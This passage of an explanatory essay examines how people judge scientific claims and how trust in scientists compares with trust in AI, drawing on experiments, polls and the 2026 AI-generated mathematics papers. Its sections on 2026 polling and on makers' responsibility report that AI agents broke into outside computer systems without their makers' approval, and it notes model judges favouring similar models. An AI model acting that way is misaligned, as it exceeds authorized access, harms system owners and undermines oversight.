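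Only the critical reminder lowered belief significantly compared with the landscapes. It also lowered belief more than the reminder about science did, but that difference was significant only when the researchers included people who had failed the attention check. The reminder about science did not make people more gullible, although listing three benefits of science may be too weak an exercise to change anyone's trust.

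The effect of the reminder to think critically did not differ significantly between the versions with and without scientists, and none of the experiments included a true article. We therefore don't know whether the reminder made people better at spotting false claims or just more doubtful about everything.

### Judging by appearance

People who know no virology cannot judge whether a virus came from a laboratory, so they look for signs of expertise, as Goldman recommends. But dishonest writers can often copy the signs that laypeople recognize.

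*Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation* (2024) describes interviews in which older adults read false health claims, including one that eating cashews is equivalent to taking the antidepressant Prozac. The mere presence of scientific evidence convinced many of them. One person who saw through the cashew claim reasoned that cashews probably do contain a relevant compound, but not enough to affect depression. This person had to consider the content of the claim and know that the dose matters.

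How much a sign is worth depends on how many false claims carry it. Suppose that half of the claims a reader meets are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the false ones cite a scientist. The probability that a claim with a citation is sound is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

Suppose true and false claims are equally common, and 90% of true claims cite scientists. If dishonest writers learn to cite scientists in 80% of false claims, the probability that a claim citing scientists is true falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%, so the citation is almost no evidence that the claim is true. A reader who learned to rely on citations when fewer false claims had them will now trust them too much.

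Knowing about research methods offers some protection. O'Brien and colleagues found that people who knew more about methods believed the false articles less in all three experiments that measured this knowledge. But in the tumor experiment, citing scientists swayed these people more than it swayed others, apparently because one of the texts described the retracted study in detail without mentioning the retraction. The study was a peer-reviewed experiment, which is what people learn to look for in a methods class. The virus experiments did not show this greater effect, so it may have been chance.

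### Brain scans, jargon and graphs

If people judge by appearance, details that look scientific but add no evidence should also persuade them. The best-known test of this is a 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes and builds on that study. Participants rated explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. A bad one just restated the finding as people making more mistakes when they judge what others know.

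Some explanations also included the claim that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, although this claim didn't help explain the effect. Adding it made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to 48 experts.

This effect has mostly survived replication. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the test of bad explanations five times. Across these replications and the original study, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations. That is close to the average effect of citing scientists in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues (0.43), though those experiments measured belief in a claim rather than satisfaction with an explanation.

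Väth and colleagues found in an online study of 430 people that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations mostly among people with less expertise. Yet people at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, so they were not judging by appearance alone. When they ran the study in classes, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated one good explanation lower with the brain scans (0.28) than without them (0.83), on a scale from −2 to 2.

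Pictures of brains are much less persuasive than people commonly believe. Also in 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people agreed more with an article about using brain scans as lie detectors if a brain image appeared beside it. The difference was 0.26 points on a four-point scale. Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people. With the original data included, the difference was only 0.07 points and not statistically significant. Michael and colleagues suggest that a picture may add little to an article that already talks about the brain.

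The effect of jargon from other sciences has also been hard to replicate. A 2016 study by Emily Hopkins and colleagues reported that people like explanations more when they contain irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological process. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this in three preregistered experiments. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failed replication. But participants in that replication did not rate good explanations significantly higher than bad ones, so it may have been a poor test.

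In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that people believed more strongly in a drug after seeing a simple graph of its effects. They thought the graph persuaded people because it looked scientific. Dragicevic and Jansen, in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, ran four replications to test whether the graph instead helped people understand how well the drug worked. People who believed the claim more for that reason would not have been misled. The replications did not reproduce the original findings, and Aviz's page of materials for the study, which has the same title, reports that the chart did seem to help understanding.

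Of these four effects, only the effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience to the text has held up reasonably well. People seem to respond more to a statement that sounds like an explanation than to decoration that looks scientific.

### Imitating institutions

People with money or patience can imitate the institutions that laypeople rely on to vouch for scientific claims. *Who Speaks for Science?* (2021) argues that special interests target people who trust science but cannot distinguish good science from bad. If so, someone who believes junk science may trust scientists as much as anyone else does, and telling her to trust them more will not help.

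Predatory journals charge authors fees and publish their papers with little or no real peer review. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent versions of an invented cancer study to 304 open-access journals. The study had serious errors that any competent reviewer should have noticed. By the time he published his results, 157 journals had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. A layperson who looked up one of the accepted papers would have found it in a publication labelled a scientific journal.

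Experts can tell many of these journals apart. In 2017 Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues reported that they had invented an unqualified scientist, Anna O. Szust, and applied in her name to be an editor at 360 journals. Forty of 120 suspected predatory journals offered her a post, but none of 120 journals in an established index did. So the index was a good guide, but few laypeople know it exists.

Companies can also hire real experts. In the late 1980s the tobacco company Philip Morris started a program it called "Whitecoat" to recruit scientists to dispute the evidence on secondhand smoke. The company preferred scientists with no known connection to the industry. Their credentials were real, so checking them would have reassured a layperson.

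Trust in science can even make tobacco companies' efforts to spread doubt more effective. A smoker who expects scientists to settle whether smoking is harmful has a reason to wait for their answer before quitting.

The petition Anderson found online, which opposed the climate consensus, also imitated an institution. In 1998 its organizers mailed it to scientists with an article laid out like a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The Academy had to announce that it had nothing to do with the petition or the article.

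Sometimes a misleading claim comes from a real journal. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* (2022) notes that the website Retraction Watch had counted 250 retracted papers about Covid-19, and that many were associated with popular misinformation, such as the supposed role of 5G phone networks. Language models may add to the problem, because they make it easy to write a paper that looks like research.

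### Trusting more or distinguishing better

Trusting science more does not necessarily make a person better at telling sound claims from false ones. Suppose Anna and Ben each read 50 sound scientific claims and 50 false ones. Anna believes 90% of both, so she is right about 45 sound claims and 5 false ones. That is half the total, no better than guessing. Ben believes 80% of the sound claims and 20% of the false ones, so he is right about 40 of each, or 80% of the total.

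Anna would be right half the time if a campaign persuaded her to believe every claim, and also if a warning led her to believe only half of the true claims and half of the false ones. To do better, she has to believe true claims more often than false ones. The experiment on reminders didn't include a true article, so it can't show whether the critical reminder helps readers do this. If the reminder lowers belief in true articles as much as in false ones, then, like Anna's warning, it makes readers believe less without making them right more often.

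Anna's trust is also poorly calibrated. But the example is unfair to her in one respect, because probably fewer than half of the scientific claims most people come across are false.

### When high trust does more good than harm

In general, if a share *s* of the claims a person meets are sound, and she believes a share *h* of the sound ones and a share *f* of the false ones, she is right with probability

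*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *f*).

If 95% of claims are sound, Anna is right 86% of the time. Ben is still right only 80% of the time, because he rejects a fifth of the sound claims. Anna does better than Ben whenever more than 87.5% of claims are sound. This is the best argument for promoting trust in science even among people who can't tell good science from bad.

Some evidence supports this argument. *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* (2025) found that low trust in scientists contributed more to belief in such theories than scientific knowledge or any other attitude to science did. This does not prove that distrust comes first, since someone who believes that scientists are hiding a cure will distrust them for that reason. Warren, who summarized the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues for the British Psychological Society, also thinks that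 campaigns to promote trust could do some good, because distrustful readers tended to believe the false stories whatever the source.

But counting mistakes treats them all as equally serious. If believing a false claim does three times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, Anna does better than Ben only when more than about 95% of claims are sound. Sometimes rejecting a sound claim does more harm than believing a false one. A parent who wrongly believes that cashews treat depression may lose little if she isn't depressed, while one who wrongly rejects the measles vaccine puts her child at risk.

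To find out whether raising trust in science helps, researchers would have to raise it in a randomly chosen group and show everyone both sound and false claims, with and without scientific references. They could then measure how much more that group believed each kind of claim than the others did. They would also need to estimate how much harm is done by believing a false claim and by rejecting a sound one, and how many of the claims people meet in daily life are sound.

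The share of sound claims people encounter probably varies a great deal from person to person. If someone gets her health information from a good clinic, 99% of it may be sound, and if she believed claims as readily as Anna, she would be right 89% of the time. If she gets it from videos that sell supplements, perhaps 40% is sound, and with the same trust she would be right only 42% of the time.

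## Do the same judgments shape trust in AI?

People judge AI partly as they judge scientists. They care whether it seems competent and unbiased, and people who think science improves the world tend to think well of AI too. But Democrats, who trust scientists more than Republicans do, are more negative about AI. Many people also use AI while saying they seldom trust it.

### Four things a person might trust

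If a parent asks ChatGPT whether her child needs the measles vaccine and follows the answer, she relies on the program. Less directly, she relies on the scientists who built it, the company that owns it (OpenAI) and the government that regulates the company. She may trust some of these and not others, so when a survey question mentions only "AI", she has to guess which one the question refers to.

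Answers to questions about AI can differ widely, as a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 Americans shows. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 21% trusted information from AI most of the time or almost always. Only 5% thought the organizations developing AI represented their interests, while 47% thought they did not. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* adds that 76% thought companies were not open enough about how they use AI, and 74% thought the government did too little to regulate it. People who want more regulation may trust regulators, so the last figure doesn't necessarily show distrust in government.

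People also distinguish chatbots from the companies that make them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports international surveys from 2025, with about 1,000 people in each round. In three rounds, people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests but did not trust AI companies to do what is right. Similarly, Americans kept their confidence in their own doctors while losing it in federal health agencies. The chatbot is what Giddens would call an access point, and people may judge it by their own experience of its answers. But unlike a doctor, who can disagree with a health agency, a chatbot does not have that independence from its maker.

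### The scientists who build AI

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They surveyed a nationally representative panel between 2023 and 2025, using Annenberg's five factors (credibility, prudence, unbiasedness, self-correction and benefit). Respondents rated AI scientists the worst of the three groups overall.

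People were more likely to think that AI science causes unintended consequences, and this part of the prudence factor accounted for the difference. This worry differs from doubts about competence or honesty, since a person can think an engineer is brilliant and truthful and still worry about what she is about to release. A questionnaire that covered only competence, integrity, benevolence and openness could easily have missed it.

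The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that ratings of AI did not improve significantly from 2024 to 2025, even as AI became more common in everyday life. This is some evidence that people are not uneasy about AI simply because it is new, but a year is a short time to test this, and AI was also changing.

Political ideology and media habits predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of climate scientists or scientists in general. The five factors and ideology together also explained less of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research than in support for funding climate research or scientific research in general. Perhaps people who hear "AI" think of companies and products rather than researchers who need grants.

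### Rating a chatbot like a person

In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg had 1,502 Americans read conversations in which someone asked for health advice (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*). They told some participants that the advice came from a licensed nurse, others that it came from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and the rest that it came from ChatGPT. The table shows how participants rated each source on a scale from 1 to 7.

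| Source | Competence | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 5.60 | 5.39 |
| AI nurse | 4.82 | 4.76 |
| ChatGPT | 4.88 | 4.81 |

Both AI sources scored above the midpoint, and their scores did not differ significantly. They trailed the human nurse by slightly more on competence than on benevolence, so participants did not see AI the way Fiske thought people see scientists, as competent but cold. However, for "benevolence", participants rated whether the source was trustworthy, unbiased and likely to tell the whole story. Those qualities are closer to integrity, so the experiment doesn't show whether people think a chatbot cares about them.

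German researchers found a similar gap in February 2024, when 1,059 people read the same advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. People rated the source's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 if they thought it was a scientist and 5.11 if they thought it was a chatbot. They saw the scientist as more objective, and they trusted sources they saw as objective. The researchers had expected the chatbot to score higher, because a machine has no career or opinions to protect.

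The trustworthiness score combined ratings of expertise, integrity and benevolence. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people's ratings of a chatbot were highly consistent across these questions, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for scientists in the 68-country survey. People may therefore be rating chatbots, like scientists, largely on one general impression.

The earlier experiment also tested a warning that the chatbot's sources were unknown and that its answers might be poor. Among 508 people, the warning had no significant effect on trustworthiness. More than half of the German participants failed a question checking whether they had taken in what they read about the sources, but excluding them did not change the result. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, however, a vague sentence about uncertainty clearly lowered trust in a statistic. People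 who use chatbots have probably seen so many general warnings that they learn nothing new from another one.

The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as its source did. Landrum and colleagues included some accurate advice that goes against common sense, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates to lower cholesterol. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated such advice 0.34 points less credible than advice that sounded right. They rated advice from AI 0.32 to 0.40 points lower than the same advice from a nurse. For advice on whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, the gap between surprising and expected advice grew to 0.48 points. A chatbot that told people only what they expected to hear would therefore gain credibility without becoming more reliable.

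Patients and clients may also encounter AI through an expert who uses it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either an AI assistant or a rule book revealed the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

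People who saw the mistake rated the adviser lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence, although overlooking a course isn't evidence of dishonesty. Doubts about one quality spread to the others, as they did when Trump supporters learned of *Nature*'s endorsement. But participants did not trust the AI assistant significantly more when it caught the mistake. It was right in every version, so they may have taken its accuracy for granted.

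A medical experiment by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) gave a different result for the human expert. The 166 participants watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan and rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked the AI to check it, and 4.61 without AI. AI use did not significantly affect their ratings of the technician's integrity or benevolence. People can therefore judge competence separately from character when they have a reason to.

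Neither experiment asked people to rate the AI itself on these three qualities. The best evidence that the qualities apply to AI as they do to people still comes from the American and German studies, where chatbots scored somewhat below human experts on everything.

### Does trust in science carry over to AI?

Trust in experts could affect trust in AI in two ways. People who trust science may also trust AI because they see it as a product of science (transfer), while people who distrust experts may turn to AI instead (substitution). Both could be true of different people.

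Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found evidence in a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults that trust in science carries over to AI. With party, education and other attitudes held constant, each extra point of trust in science went with 0.22 points more support for developing AI. Both were measured on seven-point scales, so support would differ by about 1.3 points (6 × 0.22) between people with the lowest and highest trust. People with more trust in science were also less worried about AI.

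However, Palm and colleagues measured trust in science by asking whether science can overcome almost any problem or instead creates unintended consequences and new problems. The worry about unintended consequences is nearly the same one that lowered the ratings of AI scientists. Someone who expects new technology to cause trouble will expect AI to cause it too, whether or not she thinks scientists are honest. The result shows that optimism about science carries over to AI, but it doesn't show that trust in scientists does.

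Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, found the same link in many more places. Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, uses provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries. Of the hundreds of questions they examined, the best predictor of whether people thought AI was good for humanity was whether they thought science and technology make the world better.

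The strength of the link varied between groups of countries. In a group of ten that included the United States, Japan and Sweden, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science were about 14 percentage points more likely to think AI was good. In a second group of ten, including Kenya, Peru and Pakistan, the difference was 8 points. There was no clear link in the remaining four, Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, yet 66% of people with an opinion there thought AI was good, the highest share of the three groups. Optimism about science therefore can't be the only reason people welcome AI.

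In the same data, people who liked the idea of experts making decisions tended to think well of AI, which fits transfer. But people who had more confidence in their government than their compatriots did could be less favorable to AI, which fits substitution. Flanders and Nungsari warn that they cannot test substitution properly, because the survey did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace any institution. They cite Molina and Sundar's 2024 study of online content moderation, in which distrust of humans could increase trust in AI.

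The Collective Intelligence Project's ranking cannot distinguish substitution from transfer, because it doesn't show whether the people who trust chatbots also trust the other groups. Its respondents trusted chatbots more than elected representatives or religious and community leaders. Of the groups it asked about, they trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. Suppose 60% of people trust chatbots and 40% trust politicians. The ranking would be the same whether everyone who trusts politicians also trusts chatbots, as transfer predicts, or nobody trusts both, as substitution predicts. And since doctors and research institutions ranked highest, most people had evidently not stopped trusting experts.

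The experiment by Landrum and colleagues comes closer to a real test because it also measured medical skepticism. Skeptics agree with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do." The table shows how strongly skepticism correlated with ratings of each source.

| Source | Correlation with competence | Correlation with benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | −0.08 | −0.13* |
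| AI nurse | 0.18* | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT | −0.04 | −0.08 |

*Statistically significant.

More skeptical people thought the AI nurse was more competent, as substitution predicts. But the effect was too small to put it ahead of the human nurse for most of them. At average skepticism, the human nurse led by 0.78 points on competence. Multiplying the correlations by the standard deviations of the ratings (1.39 for the AI nurse and 1.30 for the human nurse) suggests that each extra standard deviation of skepticism reduced the lead by

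0.18 × 1.39 + 0.08 × 1.30 = 0.35 points.

The lead would disappear only for people more than 2.2 standard deviations above average in skepticism, or about 1 person in 70 if skepticism follows a bell curve.

Oddly, skeptics did not favor ChatGPT. If they wanted to avoid the medical profession, a general chatbot should have appealed to them more than one with medical training and a nurse's title. The analysis was exploratory, so the AI nurse result could be partly chance. For now, the evidence that optimism about science carries over to AI is much stronger than the evidence that people who distrust experts turn to AI instead.

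### Is AI becoming partisan?

A few years ago, Americans' party affiliation did little to predict their views of AI. Palm and colleagues found no clear effect of party in 2024, and Landrum and colleagues found in 2025 that people's votes made no difference to their ratings of AI or human nurses. Dror Walter, who led the study of AI scientists, said in 2025 that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet."

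The parties now differ. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a national poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, published in October 2026.

| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% |
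| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Democrats and Republicans differ by 16 points on whether AI is bad for society, compared with 25 points on confidence in scientists. Among the risks of AI, they disagree most about inequality, which the parties argued about long before AI. But majorities in every partisan group see a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems.

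Republicans view AI more favorably than Democrats do, which is not what we would expect if trust in scientists simply carried over to AI. Earlier research found the opposite pattern. Palm and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Castelo and Ward that linked conservatism to distrust of AI, and in 2024 Edelman found Americans on the right more wary of a set of innovations that included AI. The studies asked different questions, so we can't be sure that the sides have switched. But the history of trust in scientists suggests they could have, since the backlash against science in the 1960s and 1970s came mostly from the left.

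Party leaders may partly explain this. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax." In September 2026 he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. His statements now give Republicans who trust him a cue to worry less about AI and Democrats who dislike him a cue to worry more.

Cues from Democrats seem weaker. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that most people disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only slightly more people trusted Democrats than Republicans with the issue, and many were unsure or trusted neither. Republicans may also have already liked AI more for other reasons, such as greater sympathy for business.

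People do not yet seem to see chatbots themselves as partisan. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters in Britain just after the 2024 election. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 62% thought the chatbots were neutral, and the rest did not clearly agree on which way the chatbots leaned. But people who suspected bias may have avoided chatbots, and so would be missing from this group.

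Landrum and colleagues tested perceived bias among people who had not chosen their source. The researchers wrote advice about whether a woman should freeze her eggs, making it sound conservative, liberal or neutral. Participants noticed the conservative slant slightly, but they did not see advice from AI as any more or less biased than advice from a nurse.

### Did the break-ins of 2026 lower trust?

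Between July and September 2026, Americans learned that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into outside computer systems. Slovic would expect such clear and alarming events to do lasting damage to trust in AI. Many people already viewed AI negatively, which tends to make bad news more damaging, as it did with nuclear power.

No poll seems to have asked the same question shortly before July and again after September, so there is no good test of this. The nearest comparison is between two polls that asked different questions. In the Quinnipiac survey, taken around April 2026, before the break-ins, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In the October poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but people usually worry more about society than about themselves, and only 49% in that poll said AI was bad for them personally. These figures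 show no sign of a collapse in opinion over the summer, but a moderate fall could easily have gone undetected.

Opinion was already getting worse before the incidents. The 55% in Quinnipiac's poll was up from 44% the year before. If a later survey shows a further decline, some of it may be part of that trend.

Navigator Research provides a direct comparison over a shorter period, and opinion moved the other way. Between September and October 1–5, the share of Americans with a favorable view of AI rose from 42% to 46%, and the share with an unfavorable view fell from 51% to 45%. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could explain the rise, but probably not the fall. But the September survey came after the first break-ins, so people may have been recovering from an earlier shock. Navigator also notes that Americans were hearing both good and bad news about AI.

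People are worried about the summer's break-ins, or about similar events. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% in another October poll, by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, thought AI was developing too fast. Without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell from either figure how much the break-ins contributed to these concerns.

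These polls also measure general opinions of AI rather than trust in a particular system or company. A break-in might reasonably lower someone's trust in the company that failed to control its agents without changing their view of a chatbot's advice on cholesterol. Pollsters would have to ask about the company and the chatbot's advice separately to detect this.

### Using AI without trusting it

Americans are using AI much more but do not say they trust it more. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who use it for research rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in 2026, and 20% now ask it for medical advice. The share who trust its information most of the time or almost always stayed at about 21%, although The Decoder reported in its headline that people trust AI less.

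Since 51% of adults use AI for research and 21% trust it most of the time, at least 30% use it for research without trusting it most of the time. That is more than half of those who use it for research. This looks like a contradiction if trust means willingness to rely on someone's word.

One explanation is that using a chatbot does not always mean relying on it. A student may ask for a list of books and then look them up, and a parent may ask what to discuss with her pediatrician. If the answer is wrong, they lose a few minutes. Another is that the 76% who did not trust AI most of the time include people who trust it "sometimes" as well as people who "hardly ever" do. Someone who trusts a chatbot on recipes but not on medicine could answer "sometimes" and still use it every day.

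The international surveys found much higher confidence in chatbots, but they asked a different question. A person can believe that a chatbot will act in her best interests, meaning that it isn't trying to harm or cheat her, and still expect it to make mistakes. The samples also differed, and people in many poorer countries are more favorable to AI than Americans are.

People who use chatbots for a task tend to think chatbots do it well. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for information relevant to their vote in 2024. Of these users, 87% found the chatbots accurate. Experience may build trust, but people who got poor answers may also have stopped using chatbots and so not been counted.

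Their confidence may have been justified. In a separate experiment, Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people research political topics with either a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. A person who tells a pollster she rarely trusts AI but uses it for questions like these may be relying on it about as much as she should, and her answer may be too distrustful.

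People can ask AI for medical advice without deferring to it, so use is a limited measure of trust. One in five ask AI for medical advice, but 81% in the Quinnipiac poll would want a human doctor involved in their care even if an AI system had proved more reliable. A parent may read a chatbot's answer about a fever at midnight and still wait for the pediatrician before deciding what to do.

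## Where do scientists stop being a good guide to trust in AI?

A parent who reads a chatbot's answer about a fever and then waits for the pediatrician has a reason to treat the two differently. Other doctors could notice and complain if the pediatrician often got fevers wrong, but it isn't clear who could catch and report an AI system's mistakes if it became better at medicine than any doctor. AI systems differ from scientists in other ways too, although some of the differences are smaller than they look.

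### Who can check a system that knows more than they do?

Laypeople trust scientists partly because rivals of equal skill look for their mistakes. A system more capable than any human would have no human rivals of equal skill to do this. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, warn that critical review by humans could become obsolete as AI agents produce more knowledge.

Mathematicians encountered an early example of this on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

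The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

People could evidently still find mistakes, but they struggled to keep up. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, thought only seven were notable, and found only one with a machine-checked proof. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

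So far, volume and bad writing seem to be as much of an obstacle to checking AI's work as superior ability. But a mathematician who throws a paper away because he cannot follow it still doesn't know whether it contains a mistake.

A checker does not have to be as clever as the author, just as a cashier can check a lottery ticket without being able to predict the draw. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the three withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs.

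However, a Lean check covers only the proof written in Lean, which may differ from the original argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT produced a different proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted. Someone who heard only that the proof had passed would have trusted the bad proof.

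Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At one step, the written paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean proof needs five and so establishes a weaker result. The researchers argue that the Lean check supports the theorem but not the written argument, which still needs ordinary peer review. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

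Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose into code is harder, in general, than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any program will eventually stop. No program can always solve that problem. Their result rules out a perfect translator for every text, but someone could still carefully check one paper. If a layperson only needs to know whether a theorem is true, the Lean check may be enough, as long as someone has confirmed that the code states the right theorem.

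Most questions outside mathematics have no proofs, but experiments can sometimes verify the answers instead. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) observes that "nature is honest," meaning the physical world doesn't try to deceive the people who study it. If an AI system predicts that a drug will lower blood pressure, doctors can give the drug to half of a group of patients and compare the two halves' blood pressure, even if nobody understands the system's reasoning. The lack of peers matters most when nobody can test an answer soon, as with advice about energy policy for the next 50 years.

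### Do several models make a second opinion?

Other AI systems might be able to check a powerful system that people cannot. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they may share mistakes. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, just as five people who copy one source add no evidence beyond that source.

In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would produce a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported the same year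 that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. They also found that a model acting as a judge tended to favor models similar to itself, a bias that would be a fault in a peer reviewer. Both studies tested models that are now old.

Suppose that two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they err independently and pick wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is wrong only 0.4% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and that their wrong answers then match 60% of the time. They agree on the right answer for 85% of questions and on a wrong one for 3%, so the probability that an agreed answer is wrong is

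0.03 / (0.85 + 0.03) = 3.4%.

That is about eight times the risk with independent models but a third of the risk of asking one model, so asking a second chatbot still helps.

Human experts share mistakes too, since they read the same textbooks. Two wrong answers may also match because one wrong option is tempting or the answer key is wrong. Researchers would have to give human experts the same questions to find out whether models share mistakes more often than people do.

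One model's answers also don't always support another's results. The ACS article's writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about one of the company's high-profile results, and the answer dismissed it as "a serious hallucination," though that dismissal may have been the mistake. Bastounis and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, to look for mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, and its answer identified the one about derivatives. They had told the model that they were worried about that step, which may have influenced the answer, but they could check it by comparing the paper and the code themselves.

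A parent who wants a second opinion on a chatbot's advice will probably learn more from a pediatrician than from another chatbot, because the pediatrician's mistakes are more likely to have different causes from the first chatbot's. This advantage shrinks if the pediatrician has also asked a chatbot.

### Trust in the machine or in its makers?

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can betray the people who rely on it, like the nurse in the example of Baier's account, or only disappoint them, like the refrigerator.

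Some hold that AI systems do not have justified beliefs, or intend to communicate anything, in the way people do. If they are right, a chatbot can give true or false advice but cannot be honest or dishonest. It also has no career to lose. So the two usual grounds for trusting scientists, their character and their incentives, would apply only to the people behind the chatbot.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from relational ethics, including Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. It describes trust in AI as trust in human relationships that pass through the AI. On this view, a patient who follows an AI system's diagnosis is trusting its developers, the hospital that installed it and the lawmakers who allowed it, all of whom owe her honesty and respect. Calling the machine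 itself trustworthy makes it harder to see who is responsible when it harms someone.

AI companies sometimes accept this responsibility. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about an earlier set of AI-generated proofs, says "we take responsibility for their correctness."

But even honest makers can build an unreliable system. Engineers train a model instead of writing its answers, and they cannot foresee most of what it will produce. The agents that broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026 did so without their makers' approval. People therefore need evidence about the system as well as trust in the company.

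Lange thinks some AI systems can be authorities in their own right. Some accounts, including one of Goldman's, require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgments. Others require only that it be in a better position to know. Lange prefers the second kind because AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. Opponents could reply that the second kind would also make a thermometer an authority on temperature, which is not how people use the word.

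Marchal and colleagues set aside the question of whether AI has beliefs, because AI affects people the same way whether or not it does. They would base trust in AI agents on demonstrated competence, good intellectual conduct, and whether people can show the agents' claims to be false. Testers could look for something like integrity by checking whether a system admits ignorance and whether its answer stays the same when the user hints at the one she wants.

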